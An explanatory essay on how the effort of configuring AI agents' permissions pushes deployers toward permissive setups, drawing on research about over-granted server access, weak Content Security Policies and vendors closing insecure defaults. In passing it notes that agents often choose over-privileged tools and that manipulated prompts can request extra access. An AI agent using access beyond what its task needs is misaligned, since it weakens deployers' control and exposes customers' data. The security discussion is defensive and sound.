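# How the work of configuring AI agents leads deployers to loosen their limits

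## What it takes to set an agent's limits

An AI agent is a computer program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions and carries them out through other software. An agent can send a shop's refunds as well as explain its refund policy, while a chatbot can only explain the policy. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines agents as systems that combine language models with non-AI components to call and run outside tools. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) also includes in its definition an objective and credentials, which are the passwords, keys and access tokens that let the agent into other systems.

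The deployer is the person or organisation that sets up an agent and decides what it may do, even if they bought the agent from a vendor. The configuration burden is the time and attention it takes to write limits, keep them current and deal with the actions they wrongly block. A deployer can avoid most of this burden by granting broad access, which produces a permissive setup, meaning one that lets the agent do much more than its task needs. Permissive setups are common in both older software and agents, but it is less clear that effort is the reason for them.

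### What a deployer can limit

The most basic limit on an agent is which tools it has. A tool is a single operation that the agent can call, such as looking up an order or sending an email. An agent that lacks the tool for deleting customer records has no direct way to delete them. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* distinguishes tools that fetch data, such as by querying a database, from tools that act, such as by updating a customer's record. Tools that fetch data can make tools that act more dangerous, because an agent that can both read private data and send messages can leak what it reads.

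A deployer can also restrict which files the agent may open or change and which network addresses it may contact. A sandbox, an enclosed environment around the program, can enforce both restrictions. An agent that has its own account with narrow permissions can do less damage than one that uses an administrator's login. Spending limits cap a single payment or a day's total. The deployer can leave decisions they would rather not make in advance to human approval, usually through a permission prompt, a request that someone approve one action before the agent takes it.

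An agent's limits can be coarse or fine. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step requires the tool it has picked, what it passes to the tool (such as the recipient, file path or amount), how much of the result goes back to the model, and how much authority a helper agent receives. Removing a tool may take one click, but limiting the amounts an agent can pass to it is harder because the deployer has to know what a normal amount is.

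It also matters whether a limit is written into the agent's instructions or enforced outside the model. An instruction to keep refunds small doesn't bind the model, which may misread it or lose track of it. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), an announcement from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a gateway that intercepts each request from the agent to a tool and tests it against the deployer's rules before letting it through. Teams can write those rules in ordinary language, and the product converts them into a formal policy language called Cedar. Teams don't have to learn Cedar, but they still have to decide what the rules should be.

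### A support agent's limits, in plain words

Suppose an online shoe shop wants an agent to handle complaints. The agent reads customer records and issues refunds. The shop and its figures are invented, but the rules are of an ordinary kind:

- The agent may look up a customer, look up an order, issue a refund and reply to the customer. It has no other tools.
- It may open only the record of the customer who wrote in. It sees the name, the orders and past refunds, and never card numbers or staff notes.
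- It may read the refund policy. It may not change that document or open any other file.
- It may contact the shop's database and the payment company, and no other network address.
- It works through its own account, which can issue refunds but cannot change prices, export customer lists or create new accounts.
- A refund goes back to the card that paid for the order and never exceeds the price paid. The day's refunds together stop at 1,000 dollars.
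- A member of staff must approve any refund above 50 dollars, and any third refund to the same customer within 90 days.

The approval rule follows standard advice. OpenAI recommends that agents pass high-risk decisions, such as large refunds, to a person, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*.

The list is still incomplete. One customer paid with a gift card, so there is no bank card to refund. Another writes from a work email address that the shop doesn't have on file, so the agent can't tell whose record it may open. Most complaints are about boots, which cost 140 dollars, so most refunds go to a manager and the agent saves little time. Someone also has to find out which of the payment company's permission settings, if any, allows refunds but not exports.

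That last problem is a common complaint. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 56.1% wanted finer controls over what agents can do or reach. The paper notes that agents rely on the permission systems of ordinary operating systems, which weren't designed to make such fine distinctions.

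### Three costs and a decision rule

Setup is the part of the work that people notice first. For the shoe shop, it takes a few hours from staff who know the refund policy and the payment system, and one person may not know both.

After setup, an agent's limits need upkeep for as long as it is in use. Whenever a shop starts selling in a second country, changes its payment company or extends its return period at Christmas, somebody must remember to revise the agent's rules. Firms met this problem long ago with human staff. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) recounts that the ideal was always to fit access to each task, but enterprises settled for fitting it to each job role because no one could reissue a person's rights every time the task changed.

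Limits can also block legitimate actions, such as the gift-card refunds that should have gone through. Michael and Roesner give an example from travel, where a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines will block a customer's booking through a small specialist agency. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes that researchers judge access controls by their false denials and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they stop. Reducing one of these burdens can increase another. Careful rules block less legitimate work but take longer to write, and rules that refer every doubtful case to a person move the effort from setup to the working day. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured the combined time spent writing rules and answering prompts, and found that writing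 rules in advance reduced the number of prompts without reliably reducing the total time.

A deployer who weighs only cost will leave the agent open when

setup + upkeep + blocked work > (share of the loss the deployer bears) × (fall in accident probability) × (size of the loss).

The left side is what the limits cost, and the right side is what they save the deployer on average. In an invented example, the shoe shop's limits cost 2,800 dollars in one year, made up of 600 for setup, 1,200 for upkeep and 1,000 for blocked work. They cut the yearly risk of a serious accident, such as a leak of the customer list, from 4% to 1%. If the accident would cost 60,000 dollars and the shop would bear all of it, the limits save an average of 0.03 × 60,000 = 1,800 dollars. This is less than they cost, so the shop leaves the agent open. The limits would pay for themselves only if the loss were more than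 about 93,000 dollars or if they cut the risk by more than about 4.7 percentage points.

Now the vendor ships a ready-made preset for refund agents, and the total cost of setting the limits drops to 600 dollars. The limits would still save the shop 1,800 dollars, so it switches them on, even though the danger is the same as before.

If the shop bears only a quarter of the loss and its customers bear the rest, the same preset saves the shop 0.25 × 1,800 = 450 dollars. That is less than the 600 dollars the preset costs, so the shop leaves the agent unrestricted again, even though the limits would save the shop and its customers together 1,200 dollars more than they cost. The shop itself comes out ahead only if its share of the loss rises above one third or the cost of the preset falls below 450 dollars. Making limits easier to set therefore works up to a point, which depends on who pays for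 accidents.

The rule treats the choice as all or nothing, but deployers can set some limits and not others. In the shoe shop, withholding the tool that exports customer lists might cost 100 dollars a year and remove two of the three points of risk, saving 1,200 dollars for a shop that bears the whole loss. That limit is worth setting even when the full package is not. So a deployer who is counting costs should end up setting a few cheap limits and skipping the fiddly ones. A deployer who has set no limits at all is probably not doing this calculation.

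Software might also write the limits. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that, because an agent's task arrives as text, a program can work out the necessary permissions when someone assigns the work, which was never practical for people. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says this general approach is difficult because the boundaries of a task are often ambiguous and a manipulated prompt may request more access than the user intended.

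### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, and the pull of defaults

The aim behind the shoe shop's list is much older than agents. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reproduces the page listing them for a university course in computer security. Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the access the job requires, chiefly to limit the damage from accidents and errors. Under fail-safe defaults, the system denies access unless specified conditions are met. A safe default applies this principle through a restrictive setting that stays in place unless someone deliberately changes it. Psychological acceptability means that protection must be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. Least privilege is in tension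 with this, because restricting access creates much of the work that makes protection hard to use.

The argument for fail-safe defaults is that they make mistakes easier to notice. A mistake in a mechanism that grants access tends to block something that should have been allowed, and people notice quickly. When a mechanism works by forbidding access, a mistake tends to let something through, which may go unseen in normal use. This is a good reason to deny access by default. It may also explain why deployers loosen limits later, since nearly all the complaints they get are about access that was refused. If a support agent cannot refund a gift card, a customer complains within hours, but nobody complains that it can export the customer list until somebody exports it.

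Least privilege is rare in practice. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a cloud vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub in which 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. Excess access persists because the people who hold it rarely use it. It is riskier with agents, which the same paper reports often choose an over-privileged tool when a narrower one would do.

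Research on defaults in other fields suggests that an agent's starting settings matter a good deal. Columbia Business School describes a meta-analysis by Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and Johnson of 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, preselecting an option shifted decisions towards it by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for an intervention that takes so little effort. The results varied, and two studies found the reverse. Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo, and a deployer could easily see a vendor's default settings as both.

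Savings plans provide some of the best evidence. *Automating Short-Term Payroll Savings* (Berk, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 7,404 employees at two British firms. Some had to sign up for a savings account funded from their pay, and others were enrolled unless they opted out. Nine months later, participation was 48 percentage points higher in the opt-out group.

The gap between people given different defaults can shrink over time. A chart in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows participation near 95% by the second month among workers whose employer enrolled them automatically. Among workers hired before automatic enrolment, it rose from about a quarter to 80% over 20 months. Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, used data from more than 100 American retirement plans and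 a British panel, and found that the gains visible after 12 months had weakened by month 36. A model in which leaving the default costs about 250 dollars was enough to fit the pattern. In the four experiments of *The Limits of Defaults*, the advantage of a default grew when people had to decide quickly and was trivial or absent when they had longer. This suggests that deployers rushing to launch are the most likely to keep the vendor's settings.

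A saver who stays enrolled in a pension never sees an error message about it, but a deployer who keeps a restrictive setting may see several a day, each a reason to change it. A permissive setting blocks nothing, so it doesn't cause these errors. The savings research is therefore a better guide to how long permissive defaults last than to how long restrictive ones do.

### Five explanations of a permissive setup

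Configuration burden is one of at least five explanations for why deployers loosen limits, and each concerns a different part of the decision rule. If burden is the cause, the effort on the left side of the rule is too great. Michael and Roesner note that people often give more access than necessary when prompts overwhelm them. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said that constant approvals defeat the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said they had three hours to deliver a piece of work and read nothing before shipping it.

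A deployer may instead want capability. Agents appeal to people because they can do things nobody listed beforehand, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* identifies this as the temptation to hand over broad tools and credentials at the start. The rule above omits the value of this unplanned work, which belongs on the left side. Making rules easier to write would not remove that value. Still, 61.7% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they would never give an agent sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give it full administrator rights.

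Deployers who don't understand the risk underrate either the chance of an accident or its size. Almost half of the interviewees in the same research said they understood what agents do only partly or not at all. In the survey, 73.0% claimed full understanding, but the researchers caution that people usually overrate their own understanding, and 62.6% also doubted whether agents do what they claim to be doing. Published warnings are available. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on adopting agents with partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, and named privilege escalation and gaps in accountability among the risks.

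A deployer who inherits a default never made the comparison. Either the vendor shipped open settings and nobody changed them, or the agent was given an existing account with all its rights. The second case is easy to miss because agents usually reach files and databases through access controls built for people and services.

Trust gained by experience also works on the right side, but through evidence. The deployer has watched the agent do well and now thinks an accident is less likely. In the survey, 57.0% were more willing to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted from experience or reputation, and 31.8% supervised less closely once an agent had proved reliable. This can be sensible, because a few hundred correct refunds are some evidence about how the agent will handle the next ordinary refund. They are very weak evidence about rare disasters. An agent with a 4% yearly risk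 of an accident has a 96% chance of a year without one, and an agent with a 1% risk has a 99% chance, so a clean year barely helps to tell them apart.

The five explanations predict different behaviour, which gives some way of testing them against a real case.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Burden | Deployers loosen limits soon after blocked work, and accept limits once a preset makes them cheap | Access stays broad when limiting it costs almost nothing |
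| Wish for capability | Deployers turn down effortless limits, and the agent uses the extra access | Most of the access sits unused |
| Ignorance of the risk | Deployers tighten the setup after learning what the agent can reach | Well-informed deployers run the same open settings |
| Inherited default | Settings follow the vendor's default, whether open or closed | Deployers opened the settings themselves |
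| Trust from experience | Access widens after months of good work and narrows after an accident | Access was broad from the first day |

Some of these are hard to tell apart. Changing a default takes effort, so an open setting left untouched could reflect either burden or inheritance. If the deployer knows about the setting and could close it with one click, effort is a weak explanation. Trust is easy to confuse with approval fatigue, the decline in attention when people must approve many requests, because both grow with use. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that after many similar requests "I stopped caring", which could be either. Trust should depend on the agent's record and weaken when an unfamiliar agent replaces it, while fatigue should depend on the number of prompts, whatever the record. A deployer who looks ignorant may have estimated the loss correctly but expect someone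 else to bear it.

The most useful evidence comes from cases where only one thing changes, such as when a vendor reverses a default or ships a preset for the same product. The reasons people give afterwards are weaker evidence, because it is easier to admit that the work was too much than to admit not having looked at the settings.

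## Server administrators and web developers who loosened access rules

People loosened access rules to get software working long before AI agents, and two groups left good records. System administrators, who look after an organisation's servers, often ask for help in public, so researchers can read what they changed and why. Web developers send their security rules to every visitor's browser, so anyone can collect and test them.

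### How administrators fix an access-denied error

When a server turns away a legitimate user, an administrator has to find the rule responsible and change it. In *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?*, Xu and colleagues (2017) examined how people had solved cases of this kind posted to administrators' online forums and mailing lists. In 38.1% of the cases, the fix introduced a security misconfiguration by granting more access than the blocked action needed. Many of these mistakes came from trial and error, which Xu and colleagues attribute partly to software that gives too little feedback about what went wrong. The figure probably overstates how often administrators grant too much access, because people take their hard problems to a forum and fix the easy ones themselves.

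Shen, Shan and Zhou, in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, describe a real case involving vsftpd, a file transfer program. A user tried to download a video, and the log recorded only "Permission denied". The administrator changed the file's permissions to 777, the Unix code that lets every account on the machine read, alter and run a file. The download still failed, even after the user was made the file's owner. The administrator then removed the setting that restricted logins to a list of named users, so that every user could log in, and the download failed again. The cause was a different setting, deny_file, which blocks files whose names match a pattern. The safe fix was to correct the pattern.

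Two of the three failed attempts expose the server to people unconnected with the video. Once the administrator corrects the pattern, the download works and the complaint stops, but the file stays open to everyone unless somebody remembers to reverse the earlier changes.

People grant broad access because it often works. If the administrator is looking at the right part of the system, granting every permission will include the missing one, and nobody has to find out which one it was. *The most dangerous command a new admin learns*, a post by TudorRaduta on a forum run by the software company Red Hat, describes a new administrator whose application keeps failing with "Permission denied". Opening the application's whole directory to everyone takes one command and ends the error. Advice from other people can make matters worse. *Multiview*, by Shen, Shan and Zhou, describes a forum thread about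 the Apache web server in which the answer with the most votes was to turn off Apache's access control completely.

The extra access then goes unnoticed. The administrator checks whether the user can now get in, and a broad grant passes that test as easily as a narrow one. Users rarely complain about having too much access, as Shen and colleagues note, so an attacker may be the first to discover it, months later.

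### Better log messages and a tool that suggests narrow fixes

Shen, Shan and Zhou presented two remedies at the USENIX Security conference in 2023. One was SECLOG, a tool that improves the messages a server logs when it refuses a request. In the five server programs the researchers examined, between 14.1% and 64.7% of the places where the code refuses access logged nothing under default settings. Many of the existing messages left out who had made the request, what they were trying to do or what they were trying to reach. The database PostgreSQL has 12 different privileges, but its standard message identified only the table, not the privilege the user lacked. The missing details were usually available in the same part of the code, so developers could have added them with little work. SECLOG analyses a program's source code, finds the points where the program refuses access and adds these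 details to the log.

To test the tool, the researchers recruited 32 working professionals and gave them six real problems, with up to 30 minutes for each. A randomly chosen half saw the ordinary messages, and the rest saw the improved ones. Everyone had read a guide to the relevant settings beforehand. The group with ordinary messages made 27 insecure fixes in 96 attempts and left about a fifth of the tasks unfinished. The group with improved messages made one insecure fix and finished every task. The improved messages also cut diagnosis time by 64.2% on average.

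In one of the PostgreSQL problems, a user needed a little-used privilege called REFERENCES to link one table to another. Some participants who saw the ordinary messages guessed at better-known privileges, and when those failed they granted ALL, which also lets the user change and delete data. Eight of the 16 participants in that group granted ALL, and nobody in the group that saw the better message did. Granting ALL takes about as much typing as granting REFERENCES, so it saved them only the effort of finding out which privilege was missing. In later interviews, people who had granted ALL said they would have granted only the necessary privilege if they had seen the better message. Their answers may reflect hindsight, since someone had already pointed out the mistake, but the comparison between randomly assigned groups supports them.

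A clear error message doesn't always stop people from granting too much access. In a second experiment, for the Multiview tool, three participants got a message that correctly reported a missing search permission somewhere along a file's path. They pasted it into a search engine and copied a forum command that opened all the directories involved to every user on the machine.

Multiview searches for a narrow fix automatically. It replays the refused request in a copy of the server and switches individual checks off and on until it finds the rule that blocked the request. It then tries different ways of relaxing that rule, such as admitting one more person, opening one more directory or allowing one more type of action. Among similar changes, it keeps those that grant the least access. The administrator then chooses from a short list of options that shows how each would change who can access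 what.

The experiment had 20 participants, 11 professionals and 9 graduate students. Each solved some of five problems with Multiview's report and the others without it, and all could search the web. A security expert judged the results. Shen and colleagues found that with the report, insecure fixes fell from 44% to 2% and diagnosis took 62% less time. In one problem, a student volunteer needed to see this year's university applications. Seven of the ten people without the report chose an insecure fix. The most common was to make the student an admissions officer, which also gave the student access to financial records. One person with the report made the same change after ignoring the part about its consequences. On the easiest problem, which needed little diagnosis, nobody made an insecure change, with or without the report.

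These were small experiments by a team testing its own tools, without the pressure of an angry user waiting for an answer. Multiview failed on 23 of the 112 real cases the team reproduced, mostly because the fault lay in a component it didn't cover. But the drop from 27 insecure fixes to one, or from 44% to 2%, is far too large to be due to chance.

### How to read a Content Security Policy

Web developers face a similar choice with Content Security Policy (CSP), a set of rules that a website sends with a page and the visitor's browser enforces, mainly to stop cross-site scripting. Suppose the shoe shop's website shows customer reviews without removing or disabling any code in them. An attacker can then post a review that contains a script, and the browser of everyone who opens the page will run it as though the shop had written it. The script could read a visitor's account details or place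 an order.

CSP is a second line of defence for when the site has made that mistake. The shop might send this policy, which is invented but uses common settings:

```
Content-Security-Policy:
  default-src 'self';
  script-src 'self' ajax.googleapis.com 'unsafe-inline';
  object-src 'none';
  report-uri /csp-reports
```

- The `default-src` line lets the browser load images, fonts and other material only from the shop's own site, unless another line sets a different rule.
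- The `script-src` line covers scripts. They may come from the shop's site or from a Google address that hosts popular code libraries. The keyword `'unsafe-inline'` also allows scripts written directly into the page.
- The `object-src` line blocks plug-ins such as Adobe Flash, which can run scripts of their own.
- The `report-uri` line gives an address to which browsers report violations of the policy.

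The policy would not stop the malicious review, because the attacker's script sits directly in the page, where `'unsafe-inline'` allows it to run. Deleting that keyword would still leave the page open to attack, because the Google address hosts AngularJS, a library that treats marked parts of a page as instructions. An attacker can load the library from the trusted address and write the instructions into the review.

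### Why most policies gave no protection

*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo et al., 2016) measured how common such holes were. The researchers, all at Google, searched an index of about 106 billion web pages, found policies on more than 1.6 million hosts and removed duplicates to leave 26,011. They then used an automated check for known bypasses, which flagged policies that allowed inline scripts, left plug-ins unrestricted, accepted scripts from any host or trusted a particular host that an attacker could exploit.

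The check found a way round 94.72% of the policies. Some were only in test mode or had another purpose, such as stopping other sites from embedding the page, but the share was almost the same, at 94.68%, among the 22,425 policies that were in force and restricted scripts. Most of these failed because of `'unsafe-inline'`, which 87.63% contained without anything to cancel it. Only 2,437 policies avoided the obvious faults, and the check still found a way round 51.05% of those, mainly through the hosts they allowed.

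Longer lists of trusted hosts were easier to bypass. The median policy trusted 12 hosts, and at that length Weichselbaum and colleagues could bypass 94.8% of policies, while very short lists were fairly safe. Of the 15 hosts that developers trusted most often, 14 could be used to bypass a policy, two of them only if the policy also had another unsafe setting. Some of these hosts return a script that begins with whatever text the requester supplies, which is harmless until a policy treats everything from that host as safe. A developer who adds a host to allow one script also allows everything else the host serves. The lists of permitted commands in coding agents' configuration files can likewise allow more than the deployer intended.

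Lists also become less secure as they age. Roth, Barron and colleagues, in *Complex Security Policy*, used the Internet Archive to track the policies of 10,000 prominent sites over time. They found that an attacker could bypass some apparently secure lists because a trusted domain name had expired or was misspelled. Anyone who registers such a name can serve scripts that the policy will accept.

Weichselbaum and colleagues suggest that `'unsafe-inline'` is so common because older websites are full of small scripts written into their pages, such as the code that runs when a visitor clicks a button. A developer who removes the keyword has to move or rewrite every one of these scripts, or parts of the site stop working. The researchers add that some sites may have been partway through this work.

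Some developers can't remove `'unsafe-inline'` from their site's CSP on their own. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Steffens and colleagues on how outside content complicates CSP. They assumed that a site's own developers wanted to remove the setting, and looked for what would still prevent it. On 86% of sites, scripts running on the page kept adding their own inline code, so a strict policy would have broken something. If those scripts come from an advertising or analytics company, the site's developers can complain to the company or drop its service, but they can't rewrite its code.

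### One-time tokens in place of host lists

Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that host lists were unworkable for complex sites and proposed trusting individual scripts instead. A policy of this kind is much shorter:

```
Content-Security-Policy:
  script-src 'nonce-random123' 'strict-dynamic';
  object-src 'none'
```

Each time someone requests a page, the server generates a random token, called a nonce. It puts the token in the policy and attaches it to every script the developers have approved. The browser runs only scripts that carry the matching token. An attacker who puts a script in a review can't predict the token for the next visitor's page, so the browser doesn't run that script. The keyword `'strict-dynamic'` extends the trust in an approved script to any scripts it loads.

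The researchers had tried both methods on Google Maps Activities, an application with 4 million monthly users. In February 2015 the team introduced a policy that relied on a list of hosts as well as tokens. They had to make five major changes to it that year as the application and the services it used changed. The list grew to 15 long addresses, and at least one of them still gave attackers a way in. The team then tightened the policy by dropping the list, keeping the tokens and adding `'strict-dynamic'`. The scripts already carried tokens, so the switch required no rewriting, and by the time of the paper the team hadn't needed to change the policy again.

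Switching would take more work for other sites. Developers must still remove inline click handlers and similar code before a token policy will work, so the method avoids most of the upkeep but still requires much of the setup. It also can't stop an attacker who inserts text inside an approved script.

Chromium, the project behind Chrome, has adopted the same standard. Its *Web Mitigation Metrics* counts a policy's script rules as reasonable only if they rely on tokens or on fingerprints of approved scripts, not on lists of trusted servers.

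### Policies a decade later

Helme (2026), in *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, found 170,057 Content Security Policies (CSPs) among the 819,002 popular sites that responded, more than double the number in 2022. HTTP Archive's *Security*, a chapter of the 2025 Web Almanac, found CSP on 21.9% of sites, up from 18.5% a year earlier. Many of these policies contain no rules for scripts, and the most common one only makes the browser use encrypted connections.

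| Source | Percentages are a share of | `'unsafe-inline'` | One-time token | `'strict-dynamic'` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weichselbaum and colleagues, 2016 | Distinct policies, script rules | 87.26% | 0.92% | Newly proposed |
| HTTP Archive, 2025 | Policies with script rules | 92% | About 20% | About 10% |
| Helme, June 2026 | All policies | 46.8% | 24.7% | 1.6% |

Helme's figure for `'unsafe-inline'` is lower because it includes the many policies with no script rules, so it doesn't show a sudden improvement. The 92% overstates how many policies let inline scripts run, because modern browsers ignore the keyword in some policies, including those that combine a token with `'strict-dynamic'`. Report URI's *CSP at Google* points out that Google's own policy contains the keyword and is not full of holes. But only about a fifth of policies with script rules have a token, so roughly seven in ten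 have `'unsafe-inline'` and no token to cancel it. The equivalent figure in 2016 was 87.63%, although that study counted each distinct policy once. Policies with tokens were once very rare and have become more common, but most policies with script rules would still not stop the malicious review.

### Effort or ignorance?

An administrator may grant broad access because they don't know it is dangerous, or because they don't know which narrower grant would work. Of the five explanations for a permissive setup, ignorance of the risk covers only the first case. The second is part of the configuration burden, because finding the right narrow grant takes work. When SECLOG's messages identified the missing permission, insecure fixes almost disappeared, even though the messages told people nothing new about the danger of broad grants. This is good evidence that administrators over-grant largely because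 diagnosis is slow and difficult, and that many will choose the narrow fix when they can find it quickly.

In both experiments, participants got better information and needed less effort, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Neither experiment had a group that received only a warning about broad grants, or only a safe command to paste. The participants who copied the forum command had an accurate message and still took the ready-made answer, as did the person who had Multiview's full report and made the student an admissions officer. Information seems to help most when it also makes the narrow fix the quick one.

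Ignorance is a more plausible explanation in the case of CSP. A developer who only wanted to avoid work would send no policy at all, as most sites do. Someone who lists a dozen trusted hosts and then adds `'unsafe-inline'` has done the work but lost the main benefit. They may not understand what the keyword does, or may want a policy to show an auditor. *12 Angry Developers* (Roth, Gröber and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 12 web developers, who also completed a drawing task and a programming task. The study found misconceptions about which attacks CSP prevents, as well as practical obstacles to deploying it securely. *Too complex, too time-consuming, too expensive* (Theobald, 2021), an article from the institute where Roth and Gröber worked, lists the obstacles in its title. A sample of 12 is enough to show that both causes exist, but not which is more common.

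The team behind Google Maps Activities understood cross-site scripting, but its host list still had a hole. Its rules became tighter when they took less work to maintain. Google's results since then also look favourable. Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting* says that cross-site scripting fell from 30% of Google's payouts for reported security flaws in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023. Report URI sells CSP monitoring, though, and the share could also have fallen because Google added other defences or paid more for other kinds of flaw.

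Web security settings improve fastest when site owners have nothing to do. Helme, who runs Report URI, attributes several large jumps in other security settings to a single company, Cloudflare, which switched them on for the sites it serves. In ten years of data, Report URI found that controls a provider can switch on improved steadily, while those that need someone to finish the configuration did not. HTTP Archive found a CSP on 95.97% of sites made with GoDaddy's website builder, against about a fifth of sites generally. This pattern is consistent with the work of configuration deterring owners, but it is equally consistent with owners keeping the defaults they inherit, since most of those using GoDaddy's builder have probably never heard of CSP. It is also weak evidence that the policies are strict, because a provider can safely switch on only rules that won't break its customers' pages,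 and a strict script rule often breaks pages unless someone who knows the site rewrites them first.

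## Databases, cloud storage and accounts after vendors closed the defaults

Four vendors have replaced an open or optional setting with a safe default in a product that many customers already used. MongoDB makes a database that companies install on their own servers. Amazon's S3 service stores customers' files in containers called buckets. Microsoft provides the accounts that staff use to sign in to email and other office software, and Snowflake hosts large amounts of company data for analysis. For Microsoft and Snowflake, the new default is multi-factor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone app.

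| Product | Protection once left to the customer | On by default for new customers | Existing customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | Refusing connections from other machines | From 2014 in the main Linux packages, from December 2017 in every version | Open until they upgraded, and sometimes afterwards |
| Amazon S3 | Overriding any setting that makes a bucket public | From 2018 for buckets made on AWS's website, from April 2023 for all new buckets | Old buckets unchanged |
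| Microsoft accounts | MFA | From October 2019 | From June 2022, with a chance to opt out |
| Snowflake | MFA | From October 2024 | In stages, with a final deadline that moved from November 2025 to October 2026 |

### MongoDB and the 2017 ransom attacks

Early versions of MongoDB accepted connections from any machine that could reach them and required no password. *MongoDB Security*, a message on a software project's mailing list, described the default as "there is no security". The company expected customers to secure the database themselves. An early manual told them to run it in a "trusted environment", behind a firewall or on a private network, and listed passwords as a way to reduce the risk further. The open default also made the product easy to try. In *New MongoDB 3.6 Security Features*, a post on the company's blog, Ottenheimer attributes MongoDB's wide adoption to users liking how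 easy it was to install.

*MongoDB improves security amid new wave of ransom-attacks* (Paganini, 2017) points out that the default was bad practice behind a company firewall but not necessarily a serious risk. On a rented cloud server with no firewall, the same installation was open to the whole internet. To make it safe, a customer had to restrict the addresses it listened on, create user accounts and restart it with authentication switched on, which takes perhaps an hour for someone who knows it needs doing. *SoK* (2016), a survey of how network protocols go wrong in practice, says the instructions seem to have been hard to find at first. MongoDB gave its documentation a major update after February 2015, when more than 40,000 unprotected databases were on the internet.

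*It's the Data, Stupid!*, a 2015 post from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, found that a user had raised the problem in February 2012 and that MongoDB took a little over two years to change the setting. From version 2.6, databases installed from the official packages for the main families of Linux accepted connections only from the machine they ran on (localhost). Databases installed in other ways kept the old behaviour.

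The number of open databases went up anyway. Shodan counted nearly 30,000 in July 2015, holding 595.2 terabytes of data, and at least 35,000 that December. The most common version in the second count was 3.0.7, recent enough to have the safe default. Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!* suggests that people may have changed the setting themselves, or upgraded the software but kept their old configuration file, so the new default never applied.

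The first explanation is plausible because the safe default blocks something many customers need. If the shoe shop's website runs on one server and its database on another, the site can't connect until somebody changes the setting. The quickest change is to accept connections from every address, much as administrators who got a "Permission denied" error opened files to every user. The website then works, but the database is open unless the customer also sets a password or a firewall rule.

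In January 2017 attackers began scanning the internet for these databases, erasing the data and leaving a demand for bitcoin. At least 30,000 were hit within a week, according to *No Need to Feel Insecure with MongoDB*, an article in the database trade magazine DBTA. Most were probably test systems, but unprotected databases also held real customer data. An intruder took 10 gigabytes of private information from one that belonged to CloudPets, a maker of internet-connected toys. Trend Micro's *Hacking Groups Attack More than 20 Thousand MongoDB Databases* describes another wave later that year, in which one group compromised 22,000 servers and asked for 0.15 bitcoin, then worth about 650 dollars, to restore the data.

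MongoDB 3.6, released that December, extended the localhost default to every way of installing the software but still didn't require a password. In *MongoDB 3.6 comes hardened against database ransomware by default* (The Next Web, 2017), Eliot Horowitz, the company's chief technology officer, said that if customers turned on networking without authentication, "we can't help you at that point". He hoped that having to turn networking on would make people think. Percona, a company that supports MongoDB users, didn't consider the change a big deal, since the packages had worked this way for years. One complaint in MongoDB's issue tracker was that the upgrade notes explained how to reopen the network without first warning readers to set up passwords.

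*Database security and defaults*, a post about MongoDB's competitor RavenDB, says that RavenDB's fourth version would require authentication, or an explicit override, as soon as a customer let it listen beyond localhost. The post concedes that users will fight any measure meant to protect them. But this requirement takes effect when MongoDB's default no longer protects the customer, who has a good reason to open the network and is in a hurry.

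By January 2026 the problem was much smaller. Morag (2026), in *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back*, used Shodan to find more than 200,000 MongoDB servers visible from the internet, of which 3,100, or about 1.5%, had no access restrictions, compared with at least 35,000 open databases in December 2015. Attackers had already wiped 1,416 of the 3,100 and left ransom notes. Security Affairs' *The Hidden Ransomware Economy Running on Exposed Databases* (2026) reports a later count of 3,532 exposed MongoDB systems, all but seven of which had ransom notes. The counts differ on how many owners had escaped so far, but both suggest that leaving a database open for long is risky.

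Some of the remaining exposure comes from people copying each other's settings. MongoDB closed its open default in 2017, but Morag found 763 ready-made software packages on Docker Hub, a public library of such packages, that start MongoDB with the network open and no password. Most had few users, but two belonged to projects with more than 15,000 downloads each. Anyone who downloads one of these packages gets its open settings, and the database is exposed once someone connects it to the internet, which people often do.

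### Public buckets on Amazon S3

AWS has always made new S3 buckets private. A customer could open one to the public by writing a policy for the bucket or by using an access control list (ACL), an older mechanism that grants rights to a bucket or to single files. The shoe shop, for example, might keep its product photos in a public bucket so that any visitor's browser can load them. The risk is that someone saves an export of the customer list in the same bucket, or opens the wrong bucket.

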